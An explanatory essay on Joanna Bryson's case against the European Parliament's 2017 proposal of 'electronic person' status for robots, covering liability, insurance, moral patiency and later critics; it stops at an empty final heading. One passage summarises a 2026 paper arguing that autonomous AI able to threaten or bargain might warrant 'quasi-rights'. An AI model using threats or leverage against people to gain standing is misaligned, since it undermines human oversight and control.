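# Joanna Bryson's opposition to legal personhood for robots in the European Union

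## What did the European Parliament propose?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and civil law. It asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider, among other options, whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should one day have their own legal status as "electronic persons" that would owe compensation for damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath and later professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had opposed the proposal since its first draft in 2016 and later wrote the best-known academic case against it with two legal scholars. She thought people should not treat robots as persons at all, and the proposal could have led European law to do so.

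A legal person is anything that has its own rights and duties under the law. Humans and companies are both legal persons. A bakery that trades as a limited company can own its ovens, sign a lease, sue a supplier and be sued by a customer. If the customer wins, the company owes the money, and its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. A company doesn't need a mind to have this status. Lawmakers also choose which rights and duties come with it, so a company can own land but cannot marry. An electronic person would be another kind of legal person, a robot that could have its own debts.

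Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. Ordinarily, the victim has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove the harm and its cause but not carelessness, so a defendant who took every reasonable precaution still pays. EU law already had a version of this for products. Under a 1985 directive (85/374/EEC), a producer pays for damage from a defective product without proof of negligence, although the victim must still prove the defect.

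### The argument for a gap in the law

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), or the 2017 resolution, sets out Parliament's reasons in its recitals, the lettered statements that open an EU text. Recitals AA to AI are the relevant ones here.

The argument rests on a robot's autonomy, defined as its ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control. Parliament called this autonomy "purely technological", so it was making no claim about robot minds. The more autonomous a robot is, the argument goes, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user. Yet the robot itself cannot be held liable under existing law. The people behind it can be, when a victim can trace the harm to one of them and that person could have foreseen and avoided it. This is harder to establish when a robot goes on learning after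 its sale, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that nobody planned. The 1985 directive may not help either, since the victim must show a defect. The result is a supposed liability gap, in which a robot causes harm but no human or company is liable under existing law.

Parliament reasoned that a person injured by a robot that learns might have nobody to sue. Suppose a care robot learns over several months how an old man likes his living room arranged, then breaks a visitor's wrist while moving a chair. The owner was not careless, the programmer could not have predicted what the robot would learn in that home, and the manufacturer can argue that every part worked as designed. Parliament saw a similar difficulty with contracts, where machines may choose their own counterparties, negotiate terms and close the deal.

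The recitals do not fit together very well. In recital AD, the European Parliament conceded that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and in AE that the rules on product liability and harmful use already apply to robots. Yet AF states that traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions. Foreseeability matters mainly where the victim has to prove fault, so an unpredictable robot is a serious problem for negligence law but a much smaller one for strict liability, which, as Parliament noted in paragraph 54, requires proof only of damage and of a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. A new strict liability rule for robots, without the directive's requirement of a defect, would close most of the gap without creating a new kind of person. Insurance and compensation funds are the usual answer to the hard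 cases that would remain, such as a robot that several firms contributed to or a liable owner with no money.

### Six options for the Commission

Most of what Parliament asked for was in fact insurance and funds. In paragraph 59 it called on the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when assessing the impact of a future law, and it named six:

- (a) compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, which producers or owners would buy, much as car owners do now;
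- (b) a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a compensation fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a one-off fee and periodic contributions;
- (e) a registration number tying each robot to its fund in a public EU register, where anyone dealing with the robot could look up the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage;
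- (f) "in the long run", a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause. The status might also apply where robots take autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently.

Only (f) creates a new legal person. It is also not the option that caps what humans pay: (c) does that by itself, and a legislature could adopt it without ever mentioning electronic persons. (In paragraph 52 Parliament added that, property damage aside, a future law should not restrict compensation merely because a non-human agent did the harm.)

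Parliament left much about option (f) open, including how advanced a robot had to be to count as one of the "most sophisticated". It asked for a common definition of a smart robot that would require at least some minor physical support, which would exclude a program with no body. In paragraph 56, it said that responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot, "at least at the present stage", which is in tension with option (f). It added there that the more capacity a robot has to learn and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

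### How the wording changed

The text took two years to write, starting in January 2015, when Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament. Delvaux's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), dated 31 May 2016, went further than the text Parliament adopted. It proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to pay for damage, but did not list the rights. The committee's version, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), followed in January 2017.

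| | Draft, May 2016 (Delvaux) | Committee report, January 2017 (Delvaux) | Resolution, February 2017 (European Parliament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | "specific rights and obligations" | "in the long run"; responsible for making good damage | As in committee report |
| Ordinary liability rules | Insufficient; legal status for robots an ever more urgent question | Open question whether they suffice | As in committee report |
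| What a robot is in law | Natural person, legal person, animal, object, or a new category with rights and duties | An existing category or a new one; no mention of rights | As in committee report |
| Strict liability | The rule | One of two approaches for the Commission to evaluate | As in committee report |
| Effect of a robot's greater autonomy | Less responsibility for other parties | More responsibility for the trainer | As in committee report |
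| Robot tax | None, but possible company reporting for tax purposes | Examine a tax or fee on robots | Absent |
| Basic income | "Seriously considered" | A subject for debate | Absent |

The committee dropped the reference to rights between the amendments of October 2016 and the vote of 12 January 2017. The full chamber kept the committee's wording of the clause and cut the tax and income proposals. Genethique's *European Parliament*, a hostile account of the committee's text, already described the legal status as a "long term" aim.

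The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) collects the amendments that members proposed. Therese Comodini Cachia and Tadeusz Zwiefka, of the centre-right European People's Party, turned the claim that ordinary liability rules are insufficient into a question, in wording close to what became recital AB. Gilles Lebreton, a French member, wanted to delete that recital and have the text specify which humans answer for a robot's decisions. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, proposed a weaker version of the original idea, saying that it "might become necessary to assess" a new legal category for fully autonomous robots. Delvaux also softened her position, proposing to delete the sentence about the urgent question of legal status. Her amendment to the electronic-persons clause added a reference to robots more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict at the time, according to Parltrack's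 *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a record of her work on the file.

Another amendment listed on Parltrack stated that responsibility "must always lie with a human and never a robot". Parliament adopted the weaker wording "at least at the present stage", which leaves open the possibility that a robot could be held responsible later.

In Delvaux's draft, the compensation fund would pay victims and could also hold investments, donations and payments that robots received for their services. The committee removed the second purpose, but the adopted text still says the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, with no "but also" to follow. The draft therefore showed where a robot might get money to pay its debts, whereas the electronic person in the final text would owe damages and have no stated income unless humans filled a fund for it.

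When the committee voted, its new text was not yet public, and the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted the 2016 draft instead, as did a news item reposted as MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*. Both reported that members had just backed "specific rights and obligations" for robots, although the committee had deleted those words. The deletion came some fifteen months before 162 experts protested to the Commission in an open letter, and this timing matters when judging what outside critics achieved. Delvaux replied to the letter that Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights.

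Some early coverage strayed further from the text. In June 2016 The Verge's *EU proposal would classify robots as 'electronic persons'* said that owners would have to pay social security on their robots' behalf, and ITPro's *Should working robots be considered "electronic persons"?* raised pension contributions. The draft does not link electronic personhood to either payment. Delvaux worried that automation would drain social security systems, and she suggested that companies might have to report how much robots contributed to their results, for tax and social contributions. An annex said they should disclose the number of smart robots they used, their savings in social security contributions and the share of their revenue that came from robotics and AI. These duties fall on companies, and the electronic-persons clause is in a different part of the draft, among the liability options, and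 does not mention tax or pensions. The mistake was easy to make, though, because the clause referred to robots' "obligations" but named only one.

### A request and two vote counts

Parliament's proposals were not law, but a request made under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament ask the Commission to propose legislation. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons, as the law firm Dentons pointed out. If the Commission had agreed, it would still have had to study the options and draft a directive, which Parliament and the member governments would then have had to pass.

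Electronic persons were a minor part of the request. Delvaux's committee report asks the Commission to study the idea but does not mention it in the annex, which sets out what the proposed directive should contain. On liability, the annex calls for obligatory insurance backed by a fund, and for the Commission to evaluate strict liability against a "risk management" approach, which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk.

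The committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Sources conflict on the plenary vote. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017), a news report dated the day of the vote, gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an entry in its legislative database, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. Which count is the final tally remains unsettled, but on either one the resolution passed by more than three to one.

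That majority is a poor measure of support for electronic persons, which took up one clause in a text that also dealt with drones, surgical robots and the shortage of women in digital jobs. Delvaux was unhappy with the result and, according to Agence Europe, blamed a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate. Parltrack lists separate roll-call votes on recitals AB, AC and AF, which suggests that members were still divided over the liability argument when they adopted it.

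## Why did Bryson think robots should not be treated as persons at all?

Bryson's objection is much older than the proposal. In 1993 and 1994 she worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on Cog, a robot shaped like a human, and people who saw it told her that unplugging it would be unethical. In Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?* (2022), a radio interview, Bryson recalled telling them that it wasn't plugged in. When they asked what would happen if she plugged it in, she would answer that it didn't work. MIT had plenty of robots that did work, but they didn't look like people and nobody worried about them.

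She thought people were reacting to the robot's shape and to films like Star Wars. The story shows that intuition is a poor guide, since people felt they had duties to a machine with nothing going on inside it. They could still be right about some other machine.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a chapter in a book on artificial companions, Bryson turned this into a general position. She explained that she meant robots should be "servants you own", although slaves are normally "people you own". She argued that servants are useful provided nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that it is right for people to own robots. She added that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons.

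Her main concern was the effect on humans. People have limited time and affection, and may give a robot what they would otherwise give a friend or a child. Organisations can also benefit from letting a machine take the blame. One of her examples was an unstaffed railway station, which may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could. But when a train fails to stop there at six on a Sunday morning, no staff are present to apologise and find the passenger a taxi to the airport. Military robots raised the same problem with higher stakes. She compared blaming a robot to blaming privates, instead of their chain of command, for American soldiers' abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

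Bryson also argued in the chapter that robot builders have a duty to back up a robot's memory off-site and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate between saving a human and saving a robot from a burning building.

### Her response to the proposal

In June 2016, within weeks of Delvaux's draft, Bryson published a blog post calling it "insane" to tax robots themselves. She wrote that no robot comes into being on its own and that rich people build the ones that matter to the economy. She suggested taxing companies on their market value instead. She also doubted that automation was causing inequality, and blamed fiscal policy.

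Bryson spent much of the post attacking an idea that was not in the draft. She thought Parliament wanted to make robots persons in order to tax them, and The Verge made a similar mistake that month. Her other argument, which did apply to the clause, was that personhood would let people dump responsibility "into a pit that you cannot sue or punish". This became the core of her later legal argument.

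On 13 January 2017, the day after the committee vote, Bryson took questions on Reddit (*Science AMA Series*, 2017). She mentioned that she was advising the European Parliament, among others. One user asked when robots should have human rights, and whether self-awareness would be enough. Bryson said it would not, because computers can already read every part of their own memory and nobody owes them anything for it. The user probably meant something richer by self-awareness than access to memory. She doubted that anyone could build a robot otherwise exactly like a human. Even then, she said, its makers could back up its mind and ensure that low social status didn't make it suffer. She summed up her view as "we are obliged to build robots we are not obliged to".

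A journalist who had read the session then phoned Bryson for *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*, published in the March 2017 issue of IEEE Spectrum. Bryson first said that a draft with the word "person" in it is probably in trouble. She cited S. M. Solaiman, a law professor in Australia, who argues that legal persons must be able to know and claim their rights, which companies can do but chimpanzees and AI systems cannot. Delvaux had already explained that she meant something like the legal standing of a company. Lawyers often use "person" this way, but the headlines about robot rights suggest that Bryson was right about how everyone else would read it.

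### The moral argument

The fullest version of her argument is in the 2016 conference paper *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*. The argument depends on the idea of a moral patient, a being to which others can owe moral duties. A moral agent is responsible for its own actions. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

Bryson accepted that a society can treat almost anything as a moral patient, including flags and books. She asked whether it should do so with robots. Robots differ from babies and dogs here because people design the robot as well as the rules for treating it, and can change either. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

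1. Designers choose what a robot is like, including its goals and whether anyone can copy it.
2. They can make useful robots that do not suffer and that a backup can replace.
3. A robot to which people owed duties would burden humans, by taking resources that their families need and by giving politicians and companies something else to blame.
4. Leaving such a robot unbuilt harms nobody, because a robot that never exists has no interests.
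5. People should therefore not build robots to which they would owe duties.

Bryson's primary claim was that people can choose not to make AI a moral patient. She also claimed that this is the most ethical choice, but described that claim as still open to debate.

Her argument depends mainly on the second premise, and her support for it is weak. She wrote that people can stay agnostic about whether AI has conscious experience, because designers can leave suffering out, and "we know we can do this because we already have". But someone who is agnostic about machine experience can't also know that no existing machine suffers. The third premise is also open to question, since dogs take time and money too, and most owners think they are worth it. Bryson had conceded in 2010 that dogs improve the health of isolated old people, and that an emotional attachment to a robot might sometimes do some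 good.

Bryson's moral argument also doesn't rule out the proposal it is meant to answer, because a robot could be an electronic person without being a moral patient, just as a company is a legal person although nobody owes it kindness. Her argument removes one possible reason for the new status, that robots deserve it. She used it in this limited way in a 2017 article with two legal scholars. They argued that no widely accepted test gives current robots moral rights, and that even robots with such rights should not automatically become legal persons, because lawmakers would first have to check for conflicts with the rights of existing persons. The moral argument can't settle whether electronic persons would be useful for compensating victims.

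### If someone builds one anyway

Bryson's conclusion is advice, and somebody may ignore it. A reader made this point under the June 2016 post, asking how people should treat a robot that became sentient anyway. Bryson did not rule this out at the time, granting that AI meeting current standards for a moral patient may be technically possible. The philosopher Petersen thinks people could create artificial persons with full ethical standing.

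Her answers have been brief. On Reddit, Bryson said that if AI built against her recommendation required a system of justice, it would need its own. The 2017 article suggests banning human-like AI, as with human cloning, or restricting it to small-scale, individual projects that nobody could sell as ordinary products. She returned to cloning on Philosophy Talk, where she said that cloned humans would be "absolutely people" with the same rights as everyone else. By the same reasoning, a person-like robot built despite a ban would have rights, but she didn't draw that conclusion. When the host asked why people couldn't build such a robot and not own it, she turned to product safety. A company has to test and understand what it sells, and she thought a robot like that wouldn't meet that standard. This is a good reason to keep the robot off the market, but it doesn't establish what people would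 owe it once it existed.

*Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) makes a more recent argument for rights that does not depend on suffering. According to the paper, some increasingly autonomous systems can threaten or bargain. If people keep deploying them without credible methods of control, giving them "quasi-rights" becomes a rational way to reduce the risk of conflict. Designing robots that cannot suffer would not remove that risk. Bryson could reply that nobody should deploy such systems, but people may not follow that advice either.

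### If moral status arises by accident

Bryson told Reddit users that people have "complete authorship" of robots. That claim is harder to accept for systems that learn from huge amounts of data, since their makers do not write each behaviour and may not know everything they have made. In Asterisk's *Are AIs People?*, the AI welfare researcher Rob Long put the odds that then-current AI systems were moral patients at 5%, rising to 40% by 2030. An interviewer pressed him for these guesses, so they are weak evidence of anything except that a specialist takes the possibility seriously. At least one company, Anthropic, does too. In August 2025 it let some of its Claude models end "potentially distressing interactions" in case they have welfare, according to a Guardian report quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective (2025).

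Bryson had anticipated part of this in 2016. She argued that machine learning does not excuse a robot's makers, because the basic principles of optimisation are well understood and designers remain responsible for effects they did not expect. Her argument about blame is convincing, but a company could be fully responsible for a system that still suffers.

Some researchers think the kind of intelligence people want may be impossible without pain and social striving. Bryson saw no evidence for this, but wrote that if someone demonstrated it, society should stop and work out through research and legislation how much agency to permit. Her position therefore allows for an exception, though she doesn't say how anyone would detect suffering.

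More recently, in *Sense of sentience*, Bryson (2025) replied to a correspondent who apparently believed that an AI chatbot was sentient. She explained that "your" AI is a small interface to a company's model, and that millions of other people have interfaces to the same model. This is a strong reason to doubt that each user has met a separate individual, but whether the shared model could have experiences is a separate question.

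### The word "slave"

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) share Bryson's view that human welfare comes first, but reject the title of her 2010 chapter, "Robots Should Be Slaves". They argue that only humans can be dehumanised, so calling a robot a slave already treats it as human.

They compare this to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants thought they were hurting a man who was really an actor. The actor was unharmed, but some participants felt afterwards that they might have killed him. In the same way, people who think of their robots as slaves would turn themselves into slave owners, even if the robots feel nothing.

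Bryson had already said that the best argument she knew against her position was a similar worry, that people who mistreat human-like machines may come to treat humans and animals worse. Her answer was the Principles of Robotics, published in 2011, which she helped write for a British research council. Under these principles, robots should not have a deceptive appearance, and their owners should be able to find out how they work. The principles address the design of robots but not the word "slave", which encourages people to think of a robot as a person. The word also invites a comparison that helps supporters of robot personhood. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who felt that refusing AI constitutional rights was "akin to" what American slave owners had said, although he ultimately rejected the comparison.

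Birhane and van Dijk also think Bryson concedes too much by debating the moral status of robots at all. In their view, robots are not the kind of thing that could have or be denied rights, and the debate distracts from biased systems and exploited workers.

### Gunkel's defence of the question

David Gunkel, a professor of communication technology at Northern Illinois University, wants more of that debate. Gunkel (2020), in *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, names Bryson among the critics who consider the subject a waste of time. He says he can't answer whether robots should have rights. But he argues that rights come in different kinds, so a law could give a robot one right without giving it all human rights. For example, two French lawyers have proposed a right to privacy for household robots to protect the family's data.

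Gunkel also describes a dispute over whether someone must be able to claim rights in order to hold them. Solaiman's test, which Bryson cited to IEEE Spectrum, is based on the view that they must, so it won't persuade anyone who disagrees. More broadly, Gunkel complains that both sides of the EU debate assumed everything must be either a person or property.

He is right that rights are separable, and Bryson's 2017 article also describes legal personality as divisible. The privacy example is less persuasive, because the family benefits and a law requiring the manufacturer to protect their data would protect their privacy without giving the robot any rights.

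### Has her view changed?

Bryson still opposes legal personhood for AI, but she now puts the case more categorically. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a May 2026 blog post, she called "Robots Should Be Slaves" early work that she and her colleagues had since developed much better, though she did not withdraw the title. Her "bottom line" was that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so legal personhood for any artefact would break justice and democracy. She argued that if people gave responsibility to something a factory can quickly copy, that thing would become "just a vector of power for capital".

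In 2016 she had said that AI moral patients might be possible but that people shouldn't build them. The two statements are compatible, since a dog is a moral patient without being anyone's peer, but her emphasis has moved from what people shouldn't do to what they can't do. The post, a short letter, doesn't argue for the impossibility. Part of her reasoning may be in the 2022 interview, where she said she suspected that a society can't hold together unless its moral agents are more or less peers.

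Schmitz and Bryson (2025) give a more practical reason in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They argue that justice only works on those who respond to penalties. Humans respond partly because they can suffer and have limited time, which makes prison worth avoiding. The robots Bryson wants people to build don't suffer and can be restored from backups, so a court would have no obvious way to punish them.

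## Would an electronic person let people escape liability?

A court can't punish a robot, but it could order a robot with money to pay damages. The 2017 article is largely about what would happen if the robot had no money. Bryson wrote it with Mihailis Diamantis of the University of Iowa and Thomas Grant of Cambridge, both specialists in legal personality. In a 2018 blog post, *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, she said the two lawyers influenced the article far more than she did.

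Bryson and her two co-authors concluded that electronic persons would help people avoid paying for harm. This is convincing if the robot takes over the liability of the humans behind it and has little money of its own. It is much less convincing if the robot is insured, or if the humans stay liable too.

### What the law could do

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that the EU could make robots legal persons. They call legal personality a fiction because a legal system can give it to any entity. In 1930, for example, a group of states agreed in a treaty to make the Bank for International Settlements, a company with shares, a person under international law.

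Lawmakers can also grant legal personhood in parts. Children have fewer rights than adults. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody could own it. American companies have most constitutional rights but can't refuse to incriminate themselves in a criminal trial. The question of whether robots should be legal persons is therefore too broad, and a legislature would have to consider each possible right and duty separately. The three authors admit they don't do this.

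Legal rights and duties can also exist without being enforceable in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, which has some force because anyone in Ecuador can go to court on nature's behalf. In 2011 private citizens used it to stop a provincial road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Duties need a similar enforcement mechanism. The International Court of Justice advised in the late 1940s that the United Nations could bring legal claims, but more than fifty years passed before it was confirmed that the UN could be responsible for its own breaches. There is still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation. A robot could likewise owe compensation that nobody can collect.

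### The Tin Council and its creditors

The main concern in the article is that people would use robots as liability shields, legal entities that protect them from liability for their own conduct. Its cautionary example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The Council ran up debts while its prospects looked good, then became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed.

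The creditors couldn't sue the Council in an English court, and it had nothing to pay them with. They sued the member states instead, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the creditors. Their contracts were with the Council, a separate legal person. The judges found no rule in English or international law that made its members liable for its debts, so any payment by the states would be voluntary.

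They needed the court to pierce the veil, which means looking behind a legal entity and holding the people who control it liable. Courts sometimes look behind an entity in this way. In the 1920s an arbitral tribunal looked behind the legal status of the Cayuga, a Native American nation, to the individuals who made it up, though it did so to help them. The treaty that set up the tribunal required it to apply principles of fairness, and the House of Lords had no such instruction. Even where company law provides for veil piercing, judges treat it as an exception. Two American scholars, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, compared it to lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

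A victim who had to rely on veil piercing therefore couldn't count on being paid. But the Tin Council was an unusual body, and its creditors lost because nobody had written a rule about who would pay if it failed. A directive on electronic persons could include such a rule, for example by making the operator liable for whatever the robot couldn't pay. The case supports careful drafting more than it supports never creating a new legal person. Parliament's proposal can still fairly be criticized for leaving that rule out.

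### Robots with nobody behind them

Veil piercing also assumes that there are people behind the legal entity. A company has directors and shareholders, but Bryson, Diamantis and Grant point out that nobody might be directing an advanced robot once it was running. Someone would have to represent it in court. It would also need money, and even if the law made its creators put some in an account, the robot could spend it. A human who can't pay may still have to apologise or go to prison, but these remedies would be useless or unsatisfying against a robot.

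This part of the argument is too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for a robot that nobody directs. People built the robot, sold it and switched it on. Dog owners don't direct everything their dogs do either, and the three authors themselves note that a victim can sue the owner when a dog bites. They also cite the US Defense Department's law of war manual, under which legal duties fall on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon, and may become heavier as the weapon becomes more autonomous. For nobody to be legally responsible for a robot, lawmakers would have to release all of these people from liability.

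The article's conclusion is also stronger than its argument. The article accepts that "very careful planning" might produce ways to hold robots to their obligations, yet it concludes that the law must ensure synthetic entities never become persons. Its examples show that new legal persons often go wrong when lawmakers forget about money or procedure, which justifies great caution but not a permanent ban.

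### Deterrence

Bryson took a harder line in her 2018 post. When a correspondent asked what safeguards would make electronic persons accountable, she replied that none could. In her view, the law mainly keeps order by making the penalties for wrongdoing clear. She and Schmitz later argued that this only works on those who respond to penalties. A programmer can easily write software that says "Don't put me in jail!", but can't make it dread jail as a human does. Companies respond to the law only because the humans who control them suffer when the company does wrong. She concluded that whoever chooses to let an AI system run autonomously should pay the fine or go to jail.

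She recommended keeping records so that investigators could find that person and prove the case. Developers would have to document how they built and trained a system, and keep the documentation secure. The system would log its inputs and decisions. Investigators could then use the logs as evidence against the people in charge, as they do with a company's accounts. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she argued that people never need to trust AI because they can engineer it for accountability.

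Bryson and the European Parliament mostly agreed on this. In paragraph 12 of its 2017 resolution, Parliament called for a "black box" in advanced robots that would record every transaction and the logic behind the robot's decisions. But the log of the care robot that broke a visitor's wrist might show only that nobody was careless. The victim would then know what happened but still get nothing under a fault-based rule. Logs therefore work best alongside strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

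Bryson's account of what law is for fits criminal law better than civil liability. Damages also exist to pay hospital bills, and money from a robot's account would pay them as well as money from a person who feared the court. Her argument is strongest when applied to the people who decide how much testing to do, because they no longer bear the full cost of an accident if the robot pays.

### An invented example

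In this invented example, a delivery robot with €50,000 of its own assets injures a pedestrian, causing €400,000 of harm. In the table's two cases with an electronic person, no human or company shares the liability.

| Who owes the compensation | What the victim recovers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| An electronic person with no insurance | €50,000 | €350,000 |
| A strictly liable operator with enough money or insurance | €400,000 | None |
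| An electronic person with compulsory insurance up to €1 million | €400,000 | None |

The uninsured electronic person is the liability shield that the 2017 article warned about. The results in the other two rows depend on the assumed assets and insurance limit. An operator with total assets of €100,000 could pay only that amount, and a policy with a limit of €200,000 would leave the pedestrian with €250,000, including €50,000 from the robot's own assets. Insurance matters far more than the robot's legal status, because the pedestrian receives the same amount from an insured operator as from an insured electronic person. If a legislature made insurance compulsory, also making the robot a person would not increase this pedestrian's compensation.

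The choice also affects whether the accident happens. Suppose a €20,000 test would have removed a 10% chance of this injury. An operator who would owe the full €400,000 saves €40,000 on average by testing, so the test is worth buying. If the operator can lose only the €50,000 placed in the robot, testing saves €5,000 on average, which is less than it costs. Insurance restores the incentive only if insurers charge less for robots that have passed the test.

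### Did paragraph 52 solve the problem?

Parliament had anticipated part of this objection. Except in cases of property damage, paragraph 52 opposed restricting compensation merely because a non-human agent did the harm. The injured pedestrian could therefore claim the full €400,000, and a law would have broken the rule if it capped awards against robots at a lower figure than awards against humans.

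But paragraph 52 covers only how much a victim can claim, and the robot's account may hold too little to pay it. The pedestrian would win a judgment for €400,000 and collect €50,000. If the robot had burned down a warehouse instead, even the claim could have been capped. The paragraph is also hard to reconcile with Parliament's suggestion that manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund might have limited liability. A manufacturer could argue that its liability was capped because it had paid into the fund, not because the robot was non-human. Paragraph 52 rules out the crudest way of limiting liability, but Parliament would have needed compulsory insurance or continued human liability to rule out the others.

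### Companies are shields too

A more serious objection is that the law already allows liability shields. When a limited company fails, its victims and creditors may go unpaid. Countries accept this because limited liability lets many people invest in a risky business without the danger of losing their homes. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant agree that companies have driven economic progress. A liability shield alone therefore isn't enough reason to reject electronic persons, and the decision should also depend on what society would get in return.

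It's hard to see what an electronic person would add. Someone who wants to limit the risk of running a robot can already put it in a company with €50,000 in the bank. This weakens both the 2017 article's warning and the case for the new status, because investors can already limit their liability without it. An electronic person would probably be worse for victims than a small company in at least one respect, because it would start with no rules of its own on accounts, directors' duties and insolvency, which company law has had a long time to develop.

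### Danaher and the Princeton workshop

The legal scholar John Danaher made a different criticism in *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood* (2017). He called the 2017 article by Bryson and her co-authors the best thing he had read on the topic, and agreed that legal personality can come in parts and can fail in practice. But he thought they had not compared electronic persons with any particular alternative. He argued that companies can already use autonomous robots to avoid liability, by claiming that an injury was unforeseeable or that strict liability violates some basic right. In his view, a case against personhood therefore needed to show that it would make things worse.

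Danaher suspected that electronic personhood might even make things better. No robot could become a legal person by default, so governments would have to legislate and address liability when they did. If they did nothing, lawyers could go on exploiting vague rules.

Danaher is right about the missing comparison, but he compares personhood only with doing nothing. Parliament had also listed insurance and compensation funds as options, and a law on either would force the same debate about who pays. He more or less accepted this, saying that he expected other legislation to work better than personhood.

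A paper that grew out of a workshop at Princeton in May 2017 supplies more of the comparison. Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues, in *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, called the idea premature. Bryson attended the workshop and the paper cites the 2017 article, so it isn't wholly independent support, but it goes further into the alternatives:

- Under strict product liability, many legal systems let a victim show that a product was less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect, without finding the exact defect. The car manufacturer would pay and could then recover the money from the AI developer.
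- The law could treat AI systems like animals, whose owners are responsible for them even though nobody controls their every move.
- Vicarious liability, under which one party answers for another's conduct, would treat the owner as having done whatever the AI system did.

These rules deal with Parliament's two main worries, that a victim might not be able to trace the cause of an injury or know which of several firms to sue. But product liability generally covers physical injuries from physical products, so if a financial program lost its clients' savings, it wouldn't help them. For cases like that, Zevenbergen and colleagues suggested making people liable for deciding to use an especially dangerous system.

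They also asked what the legal person would be. An AI system's software may run on many computers and depend on other systems, so a court might struggle to decide which parts make up the defendant. Parliament's definition partly avoided this problem by requiring a physical body. The paper's other conditions for personhood include evidence that existing law falls short and an ability to suffer in some form. The suffering condition is puzzling for a status modelled on companies. Zevenbergen and colleagues say companies can suffer financially, but by that standard an electronic person with a bank account might also qualify.

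### The debate over AI agents

Since 2017 the typical candidate for legal personality has changed from a robot to an AI agent, a program that plans and acts with little supervision. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) makes a careful case for treating some future systems as persons. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which don't. When an object causes harm, the law traces the harm to a subject or treats it as an act of God. The paper argues that this distinction will produce contradictory rulings as AI systems become more independent and humanlike. For instance, people may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, which the law doesn't allow with an object.

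Alexander and colleagues distinguish legal persons that lawmakers create and can abolish, such as companies, from humans, who exist whether or not the law recognises them and have rights because of what they are. They group a river that is a legal person with companies, because the person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. An electronic person on that model would have human guardians who could manage its money and appear in court. This would answer some of the worries in the 2017 article, but Parliament's clause didn't mention guardians.

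Their argument gives little support to electronic personhood as a way to compensate victims. They say that today's difficult liability cases may be manageable while the law treats AI systems as objects, and they are concerned with what comes later. Even then, people's strong attachments to AI systems may not make that treatment unworkable. For example, people can't leave money to the dogs they love, so they leave it to someone who will look after the dog.

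In *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should hold off for now. Citing the 2017 article, he warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. In response to Parliament's worry about machines that make contracts, he notes that programs already do so for people under laws such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and that the law attributes their mistakes to the user, much as it holds a writer to a slip of the pen.

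Chesterman would make AI systems traceable, impose strict duties of oversight on the people who run them, and require financial security against possible harm. One of his options for the future is to let an AI system act as an agent for humans but never in its own name, so that someone else is always liable. Unlike Bryson, he wouldn't rule out personhood permanently, and thinks the law might have to reconsider if a system showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability. On compensation, Chesterman is more convincing than Alexander and colleagues, because his proposals would get money to victims without first deciding what an AI system is.

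### Bans in American states

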